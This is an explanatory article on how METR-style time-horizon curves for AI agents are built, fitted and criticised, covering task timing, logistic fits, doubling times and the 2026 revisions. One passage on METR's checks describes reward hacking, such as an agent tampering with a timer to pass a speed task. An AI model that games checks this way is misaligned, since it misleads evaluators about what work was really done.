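# What capability trend curves for AI agents measure and what they cannot show

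## What is plotted on a capability trend curve

A capability trend curve charts progress in artificial intelligence. The horizontal axis shows dates, usually the release dates of new AI systems. The vertical axis shows some measure of what each system can do, or of what people gain from using it. Each system is a point, and the chart normally includes a line through the points to show how fast the measure is rising.

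The best-known capability trend curve comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests AI systems. METR ranks the systems by the software tasks they can complete, and measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human programmer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thinks this chart did a lot to create the impression in early 2026 that AI progress was accelerating.

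### From a run to a score

A model is a trained AI system, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On its own, it takes in text or images and returns an answer. An agent is a model joined to software, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it use tools and act over many steps, such as running code, reading the error message, editing a file, and trying again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a test of an agent measures the scaffold and the model together. If a point on a trend curve is labeled only with a model's name, part of its height may therefore be due to the scaffold.

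A task suite is the fixed set of tasks on which testers score every agent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's chart, uses a suite of 170 tasks. Identifying which of four files is a shell script, one of the shortest tasks, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. At the long end, getting a program that tests trading strategies to run about thirty times faster takes about eight hours.

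A run is one attempt at one task. The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so testers repeat each task. METR now runs each task six times and stops a run if it reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text the model may process. A program usually scores the runs. For example, in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from public software projects, a fix passes only if the tests that failed before now succeed and no other test breaks.

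A run's success depends on the final state of the environment, not on what the agent says about it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

Some tasks produce a graded score, such as how much faster a program has become. Kwa and colleagues converted these scores to pass or fail too, using a threshold for each task that represents human performance, so every run counts toward the chart only as a pass or a fail. If the threshold is a thirtyfold speed-up, a run that reaches twentyfold counts the same as a run that achieved nothing.

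### Three vertical axes

The vertical axis of METR's chart shows human time, meaning how long a skilled person with little prior context takes to complete a task. METR timed paid professionals on most tasks and, for the rest, used estimates or times from its own checks of the tasks. Each plotted value is an agent's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human time, that the agent is expected to complete with a stated probability, usually 50% and sometimes 80%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed in about half its attempts at tasks that would take a capable new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time, which is why the definition specifies little prior context.

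Another family of curves plots scores on benchmarks, which are task suites with a scoring rule. The vertical axis is normally the percentage of items a model gets right. On MMLU, a classic multiple-choice benchmark that runs from history to genetics, Lee reports scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3 and 86.4% for GPT-4, where blind guessing earns 25%. Percentages cannot go below 0 or above 100, and 80% on one exam is a different achievement from 80% on another. A capability index is meant to avoid these problems by inferring one scale of ability from scores on many benchmarks. The example that recurs most often is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI fixed its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single score therefore means nothing on its own, but the gap between two models' scores is informative.

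The remaining family plots uplift, which is how much faster or better people work with AI than without it, or with one model than with another. Uplift is expressed as a multiplier and estimated from controlled trials or surveys. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI multiplied the value of their work. The median answer was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. These three answers form a trend curve, but the last was a prediction, and the dates refer to when the work is done rather than when any model was released.

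Uplift curves also differ in whether they plot speed, meaning how many times as long the same tasks would have taken without AI, or value, meaning how many times more useful the person's output has become. A researcher whose agent builds an interactive dashboard in ten minutes may have saved days of labour on something the project hardly needed, a large gain in speed but a small one in value. METR's respondents reported a median speed gain of 3x, well above any of their median answers on value.

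### A time horizon is not a running time

The hours in a time horizon describe how difficult a task is, measured by how long it takes a human. METR explicitly rejects the common interpretation that an agent with a five-hour time horizon can run unattended for five hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a task that takes a programmer an afternoon may take an agent an hour or much less. They are faster largely because they take fewer actions, since they often write the code in one go and have less to look up.

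Measuring an agent's running time gives quite different numbers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked on a user's request before it stopped. The median was around 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, was about 42 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of the same period, was nearly five hours. The two figures do not conflict, because only Anthropic's measures running time. The conditions also differ, since Claude Code stops to ask questions and its users interrupt it, while METR's agents work through a test with no human present.

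An agent can also run for far longer than its horizon. METR gives the example of a thousand maths problems that each take a person an hour. It counts this as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split the problems between them. An agent with a one-hour horizon might work through them unsupervised for days, getting about half wrong, and its horizon would still be one hour.

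### Logarithmic axes and doubling time

Time horizons cover too wide a range for a linear axis, where equal distances represent equal increases in time. Kwa and colleagues estimated 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, which is 3,300 times as long. If a linear chart put o3 eleven centimetres above the baseline, GPT-2 would be about a thirtieth of a millimetre above it, and every model from before about 2023 would be too close to the baseline to distinguish from it.

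On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the distance from 1 minute to 10 minutes is the same as the distance from 10 minutes to 100. Exponential growth, which means multiplying by the same factor every year, curves upward more and more steeply on a linear axis but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one. The slope of that line shows the rate of growth.

People usually quote the rate as a doubling time, the calendar time in which the fitted trend doubles. (A fit is the line or curve that a statistical procedure places as close as it can to the points.) Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date and got a doubling time of 207 days, or roughly seven months. To turn a doubling time of *d* months into growth per year, count the doublings that fit into a year, 12/*d*, and raise 2 to that power:

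- doubling every 7 months: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times a year
- doubling every 3.6 months: 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10 times a year

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so the two trends diverge quickly. After two years, the slower trend has grown about 11-fold and the faster one about 100-fold.

Indices are normally plotted on a linear axis, where a straight line means equal additions over equal periods. Epoch AI puts the rise in the best ECI score at 14 points a year since September 2024. The same models can show linear growth on the ECI and exponential growth on METR's chart, mostly because the units differ. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Linear growth on the ECI therefore doesn't mean that progress is slower than METR's chart shows.

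A straight line is also easy to extend into the future. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with epidemic charts, found that a logarithmic scale helped people foresee where exponential growth would lead. That is an advantage if the growth continues, but extending the line provides no evidence that it will.

### What a point measures, and how precisely

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability people take it to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where traits such as personality can't be observed directly and have to be inferred from tests. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply it to AI by dividing a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, which together support a claim. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning over several steps, the task is a set of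 grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the right one. The claim that a high scorer reasons well about mathematics holds only if solving the problems requires that reasoning and exact matching accurately measures whether the model solved them. A model might score well without the reasoning if it saw the problems during training, or score badly despite reasoning correctly if it gave its answer in an unexpected format.

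A time horizon depends on the same chain of phenomenon, tasks and metric. The phenomenon is something like the ability to complete long tasks, the tasks are mostly software tasks that a program can grade, and the metric is the task length, measured by how long a human takes, at which the agent's success rate falls to one half.

Even a valid measure is noisy, because testers have a limited number of tasks and runs. A confidence interval expresses that noise as a range. If testers repeated the whole study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 out of 100 intervals should contain the true value. To compute its intervals, METR randomly resamples the existing tasks and runs, recalculates the horizon, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from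 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Such an interval accounts for chance in which tasks of a given kind were included in the suite. It does not account for the tasks being the wrong kind, so a score with poor construct validity can have a narrow interval and still measure something other than the intended capability. Many scores are reported without an interval. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

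### Describing, forecasting, relying, explaining

METR's estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. A reader might want any of these statements from that point and the line through its neighbours:

1. On METR's tasks, a GPT-5 agent's predicted success falls to one half at a human time of about 2 hours 17 minutes.
2. The best agent of August 2027 will have a horizon of about 25 hours (the same figure after two years of doubling every 7 months).
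3. An agent that gets a two-hour job tomorrow will do it properly.
4. Horizons grew because companies spent more on training, or because AI had begun to help build its successors.

They are, in order, a description, a forecast, a statement about reliability and a statement about causes, and each needs more evidence than the one before. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, similarly distinguish between describing data, predicting, and working out what would have happened under different conditions. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, treat making decisions as a further task.

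A description of a trend curve should include the scores, the tasks behind them and an interval that does not understate the uncertainty. It should also say which models are on the chart, since METR tests only some releases and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones.

A forecast also needs reasons, beyond the fit itself, to think that whatever drove the past growth will continue and that the measure will still work at the values it is heading for.

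Anyone relying on an agent needs to know how it will do on a particular job, in particular conditions and over repeated runs, which an average over a suite of tasks doesn't show. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures reliability separately from average success. Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds across repeated runs, small changes to the task and new conditions. METR itself warns that a 50% horizon of a given number of hours does not mean that every shorter task can be handed to the agent. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

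Causes are the hardest to establish, and more of the same data may not help at all. Sosa and Betancourt prove that if two possible states of the world would produce exactly the same observations but differ in the quantity one wants to know, no estimation method can converge on the right answer in both, however much data or computing power it uses. For example, horizons could start to double faster because of bigger training budgets or because of AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which AI assistance raises the pace of AI progress. Either could produce the same points on the same dates, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as an experiment or records from inside the companies.

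## How a time horizon is calculated

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the March 2025 announcement of the method, argues that agents often have the skill and knowledge for single steps but struggle to string many together. METR therefore ranks agents by task length. If the argument is right, the time a task takes a person should predict whether an agent can finish it. Kwa and colleagues found that it does so fairly well, with the logarithm of human time accounting for about 80% of the variation in average success rates across tasks.

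The calculation turns that relationship into one number per agent. METR chooses tasks, times people on them, runs the agent, fits a curve to its passes and failures, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. METR uses dates only after this calculation.

### The tasks

Version 1.1 of the task suite, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks from three collections:

- **SWAA** (Software Atomic Actions) supplies 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote them so that the suite could measure models from before 2023.
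- **HCAST** (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 157 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, from about a minute to 30 hours.
- **RE-Bench** supplies five difficult problems in machine learning research, each rated at eight hours.

The kind of work a task can contain depends on its length. According to Kwa and colleagues, tasks under a minute mostly test professional knowledge. A ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real project, such as configuring a common software package. The shortest tasks that someone might pay for individually take about an hour. One 56-minute task in the suite is to work out conversion rules from example files and write a script that converts data from one format to another.

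The steps of a long task must also depend on one another. METR describes the typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Every task must be self-contained and have a success criterion that a program can check. These requirements make scoring fair and inexpensive, but they exclude a lot of ordinary work.

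About 15% of the tasks are public, and METR asks developers not to train on them. It keeps the rest private, which makes them less likely to end up in training data.

### Human times

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in nearly all attempts at the very short tasks, but in only about half of those on HCAST and RE-Bench (286 of 558).

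A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The geometric mean of *n* times is the *n*th root of their product. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. The geometric mean limits the influence of one very slow person, and it suits a calculation that uses the logarithm of time throughout.

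Only successful attempts count toward a task's time. If half the people who try a task fail, its time comes from the other half, who may be faster or better informed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failures into account raises agents' horizons by 28–47%.

Every RE-Bench task instead has a fixed human time of eight hours, so people vary in how good a result they reach in that time. An agent passes if it matches the average score of human attempts that lasted between seven and nine hours.

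METR has no usable human timing for some tasks, because nobody attempted them or nobody succeeded. A researcher then estimates the human time, sometimes with an expert's help. The original suite relied on estimates for 21 tasks. In version 1.1, most of the longest tasks also rely on estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. The strongest agents' horizons now fall in that range, so readers pay most attention to the part of the vertical axis that is least directly measured.

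### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks. Its staff use this set to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a tool the model can't call properly. They then run the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. These runs, over a thousand in total, would in theory take about a day, but the software breaks and some tasks need repair, so the whole evaluation takes at least one or two weeks.

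The software used to run the tests can change the result. For version 1.1, METR switched from Vivaria, its own testing platform, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with Vivaria to 164 with Inspect, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. These changes are all within the confidence intervals, and part of each is random variation between runs. But when METR compared the scores task by task, it found that GPT-4o and o3 scored higher with Vivaria too consistently for chance to explain.

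METR then checks the passing runs for reward hacking, which means getting a passing score without doing the task. For instance, an agent told to make a program faster might tamper with the timer. METR looks for suspicious runs with keyword searches, language models and manual inspection. Several people review each flagged run and decide whether to change its score. They also check that the agent had a large enough text budget, since an agent that ran out would seem less able than it is.

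### Fitting the success curve

At this point METR has the agent's success rate on every task, alongside each task's human time. Success rates are high on short tasks and fall as tasks get longer, with many exceptions. The next step is to draw a success curve through this scatter, giving the agent's probability of success as a function of human time. METR uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks toward 0 for very long ones:

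success probability = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the task's human time, and *h* and β are fitted separately for each agent. When *t* = *h*, the logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is σ(0) = 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The larger β is, the faster the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The procedure picks the values of *h* and β that make the agent's actual results most probable. Suppose an agent passes three of its six runs on a two-hour task. If a curve puts the chance of success on that task at 50%, the probability of exactly three passes is about 31%. If another curve puts the chance at 90%, that probability is about 1.5%, so the first curve fits this result better. The procedure combines such comparisons over the whole suite.

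The 228 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, the largest with 20 members. An agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 gets a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To calculate the confidence interval, METR resamples families, then tasks within them, then runs.

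The method borrows from item response theory, which psychologists use to score tests. In that theory, a question's difficulty is estimated from how many test-takers get it wrong. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, so it can express an agent's ability in minutes and hours. This assumes that difficulty for agents rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that it hardly rises for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

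### Reading off the horizon

With natural logarithms, the formula for the success curve simplifies to

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the probability of success. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds with a chosen probability, solve for *t*:

*p*-horizon = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For *p* = 0.5, the bracket equals 1 and the answer is *h*. For *p* = 0.8, the bracket equals 1/4.

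Take an agent with *h* = 10 hours and β = 0.6. Its 80% horizon is 10 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) = 10 × 0.099, or about 1 hour. The rest of its success curve looks like this:

| Human time of the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 40% |
| 100 hours | 20% |

So an agent with a ten-hour horizon fails one in five attempts at one-hour tasks and one in ten at fifteen-minute tasks. It also has a fair chance of completing tasks much longer than ten hours, and its success rate doesn't drop sharply at ten hours. These numbers are close to METR's March 2026 fit for Claude Opus 4.6, which gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

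The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. If β were 1, the same ten-hour agent would have an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to β between about 0.8 and 1. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ considerably in how reliably they complete short tasks. The formula gives a horizon for any probability, including 17 seconds at 99% for the agent in the table, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it has too few suitable tasks to measure them.

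### Release dates and the trend line

METR fits each agent separately, using only that agent's results, the human times and the family weights. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so shuffling them among the models would leave every horizon the same, but the chart would lose its trend.

The trend comes from a second, much simpler calculation, the straight-line fit to the logarithms of the horizons. The release date is the day on which the developer first announced the model:

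log(horizon) = *a* + *b* × release date

If horizons follow the line, they double every (log 2)/*b* days. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, so horizons grew by about a third of a percent per day. The 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

The exponential growth is therefore a pattern that METR observed across models, not an assumption built into the success curve. The same procedure could have shown a new model with a shorter horizon than its predecessors, or horizons that grew by a fixed number of minutes each year. METR also tried a straight line in plain hours and a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity at a finite date, but both fit the points up to March 2025 much worse than the exponential did. METR also rejects an S-shaped trend because the data showed no slowdown that could be used to estimate where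 growth would level off.

A straight line fitted to past points can miss a change of pace. In the paper's revised version, o3 lay well above the long-run line. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 0.6% probability that chance alone would put it that far from the line, and took this to suggest that the trend since 2024 might be faster. If the long-run trend continued, they forecast that a horizon of one month, which they count as 167 working hours, would arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2031. On the 2024–2025 trend, it would arrive around 2027, though they put little confidence in a trend based on seven models.

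### How the estimates changed in 2026

The task suite soon began to run short of tasks that were hard for agents, so METR released version 1.1 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly because a description was confusing, a grader had errors or a task was easy to cheat on.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
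| Those with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Models with horizons | 33 | 14 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement since 2019 is partly built in. METR did not rerun the oldest models, so both calculations use the same version 1.0 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. (The 196 days also differ from the paper's 207 because version 1.0 went on to include models released up to November 2025.)

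The later trends got steeper because the new suite lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. Horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes each. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, from 289 to 320 minutes. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the old and new suites measure slightly different things.

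The change in doubling time from 109 to 89 days raises the implied growth in horizons from about 10-fold to about 17-fold a year. The models in the two calculations overlap heavily, and METR attributes most of the change in horizons to the tasks and to luck in the runs. A reader who saw only the two growth rates might reasonably conclude that AI progress had sped up.

The longer tasks narrowed the uncertainty for strong agents. The top of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon with version 1.0 to 2.3 times with version 1.1.

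In March, METR removed a penalty on large values of β that it had mistakenly included in the fit. The penalty had made every success curve slightly too shallow. For strong agents, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons were inflated. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 predate this correction.

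By May, the new suite also had too few long tasks. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1. In this range, even doubling the horizon makes little difference to the success rates the formula predicts. Take two agents, both with β = 0.6, one with a horizon of 20 hours and the other with a horizon of 40. On an eight-hour task, their predicted success rates are 63% and 72%. On a 30-hour task, about the longest in the suite, they are 44% and 54%. That gap amounts to about three extra passes among the 31 long tasks, and a few unusually easy or hard tasks could produce or hide it. For the 40-hour agent, the curve also crosses 50% at a length where the suite has no tasks, so the horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

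### The November 2026 update

Measuring stronger agents required longer tasks, which METR added in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR estimates some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Other new tasks are open-ended and call for judgment, and agents did worse on these.

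The headline results continue the earlier trend. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR trusted version 1.1 only up to 16 hours, less than half of a 40-hour work week.

A rough calculation shows the two figures are consistent. On version 1.1, o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 121 minutes, and reaching 40 hours from there takes 4.3 doublings. GPT-6 Astra's result appeared 19 months later, so horizons doubled at least once every 4.4 months, and somewhat faster if one counts only up to the model's release. At the original pace of one doubling every seven months, the best agents would have reached only about 13 hours. The two horizons come from different suites,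 but an error of a few hours in either would not bring the pace back to seven months.

The 3.6-month doubling time is about 110 days, which is almost the same as version 1.0's figure for the period since 2024 but longer than version 1.1's 89 days. The longer doubling time doesn't show that progress slowed during 2026, because the tasks and the models have both changed. Newsroom America describes the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, which is closer to the trend since 2023 than to the seven months that METR first announced.

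The update also relies more on judgment about how long tasks take. Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Timing a week-long task properly means paying several experts for a week each, and some of them will fail. For an agent at the top of the new chart, "a work week" therefore largely means a task METR expects to take a person a week.

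## How firm the horizon figures and the trend line are

On a chart of time horizons, the slope of the trend line is much firmer than the heights of the individual points. If METR's timings made every task look twice as long as it really is, every point would be one doubling too high, but the slope would be the same. Even a tenfold error of this kind is only 3.3 doublings, which would shift the date at which agents reach a given horizon by just under two years if horizons double every seven months.

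An error changes the slope only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones, or new models differently from old ones. Much of the dispute over METR's chart is about whether its errors do that.

### The horizon of a single model

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The interval accounts for chance variation in the tasks and runs, but not for choices in the analysis. The statistician Alexander Barry examined those choices in a March 2026 note for METR, shortly after METR had removed the mistaken penalty from its fit. Barry ran most of the tests on Opus 4.6 because horizon estimates depend most on the assumptions when they are near the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

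One weak point is the shape of the success curve. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. The fitting procedure penalises these failures heavily. One failure on a task where the curve gave a 0.1% chance of failing adds as much penalty as ten failures where it gave 50%. This makes the fitted curve shallower, so the 80% horizon comes out too short and the 50% horizon too long. The suite also has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at the long end.

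Barry demonstrated this by changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a pass. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Barry then tried eleven other ways of drawing the curve, including one that assumes a 0.5% failure rate on even the easiest tasks and one that uses a rolling average of success rates. Opus 4.6's horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and 2 at 80%. Other models' horizons generally varied less.

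The choice of tasks mattered more. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks with their solutions. Leaving those out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from the machine learning problems in RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation problems, and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

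The human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to have times that are too long, so the strongest models get too much credit for passing them.

To estimate the effect, Barry added extra noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is crude, and Barry could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. A simpler test, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

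| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's own, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| Noise in human times removed | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, noise removed | 5 h 20 min |

All of these values lie inside the published interval, though the lowest is barely inside it. Most of the reasonable changes lowered the estimate, so 12 hours is more likely too high than too low. One correction, however, counting people's failed attempts, would raise the horizons.

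The 80% horizons are even less certain. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) argued that METR overstates them about tenfold because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. METR staff replied that their curve is fitted to hard and easy tasks together, so the variation already affects its shape. Moss acknowledged misdescribing METR's method, but the estimates remained far apart. For the newest model in the data, Moss's 80% horizon was about 5 minutes and METR's was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR used a method similar to Moss's and got results about twice as high as METR's. Part of the gap comes from Moss treating researchers' estimates of human completion times as measurements.

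Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the original paper, wrote a note for METR in January 2026 about how people over-read the chart. Opus 4.5 has a published horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between two models are a little firmer, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. Even so, Kwa saw little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

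### Equal multiples of time, unequal steps in difficulty

METR's formula assumes that difficulty increases as much from a 3-minute task to a 30-minute task as from a 30-minute task to a 5-hour task, since both steps multiply the time a human needs by ten. In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models.

They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results on it, then related difficulty to human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They used the same spline for every model and constrained it mainly so that difficulty could never fall as tasks got longer. The spline rose in a nearly straight line over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. There, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for an agent, so a model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30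 has improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

To test whether the flat stretch was an artifact of the fit, Nguyen and Fithian held out whole families of tasks and predicted the results on them. Their fits did better than the straight-line fit on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of the new estimates for those models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the spline and the straight line gave nearly the same estimates.

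The finding does not overturn the long-run trend, which Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge. When they plotted each model's ability without converting it into minutes, the rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to track a real underlying ability, but its labels in minutes are misleading for part of the range.

The same problem could occur for the longest tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising in step with the logarithm of human time beyond 30 hours, where METR's November suite now extends. If difficulty is nearly flat between one week and one month, a small gain in ability will look like several doublings of the horizon, but if difficulty rises steeply there, a large gain will barely move it.

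### The people behind the timings

Witkin makes the harshest criticism of the human times in *Against the METR graph*. For HCAST, the largest collection in the suite, METR recruited 140 people, mainly through its employees' professional networks. That left about three successful timings per task. METR paid participants $50–100 an hour plus bonuses, and only the fastest person on a task got the bonus for speed. Witkin concludes that most participants would have earned more by working slowly.

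Witkin's best evidence is that when METR timed people on issues from its own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers. If a task that takes a tester five hours takes someone who knows the work one hour, an agent with a "five-hour" horizon replaces only about one hour of skilled labour.

Kwa agrees that top engineers would be faster and that other reasonable conventions could shift horizons by more than a quarter, but thinks consistency matters most. The comparison with maintainers also depends partly on definition, since METR deliberately times people with little prior context. The resulting horizon helps predict what an agent can do in an unfamiliar project, but it overstates how much time the agent would save a team that knows its own code.

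Witkin disputes the argument that such errors don't affect the slope. Very short tasks take about the same time whoever does them, but specialists might finish the long ones in a fraction of the recorded time. Better timings would then reduce the figures for long tasks more than those for short ones, making the trend line shallower.

In the original paper, horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is 11.7 doublings in 74 months, or one every 6.3 months. If the lengths of tasks near two hours were overstated fivefold and those of two-second tasks not at all, there would be 2.3 fewer doublings and the doubling time would be about 8 months. With the full eighteenfold gap, Witkin's most damaging figure, it would be about 10 months, and horizons would still have more than doubled each year.

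Witkin also points out that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. This inflates the measured times of short tasks proportionally more than those of long ones, so correcting it would widen the gap between them and make the trend line steeper.

### Which errors could change the slope

Witkin also objected that METR's intervals ignore uncertainty in the human completion times, and expected proper intervals to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty throughout the calculation in late November 2026, the intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

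Kwa attributes this to the range of task lengths, which span a factor of roughly 10,000. It therefore hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, and even an error that grows with task length has only a small effect. The same error matters more over recent stretches of the line because they are shorter. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

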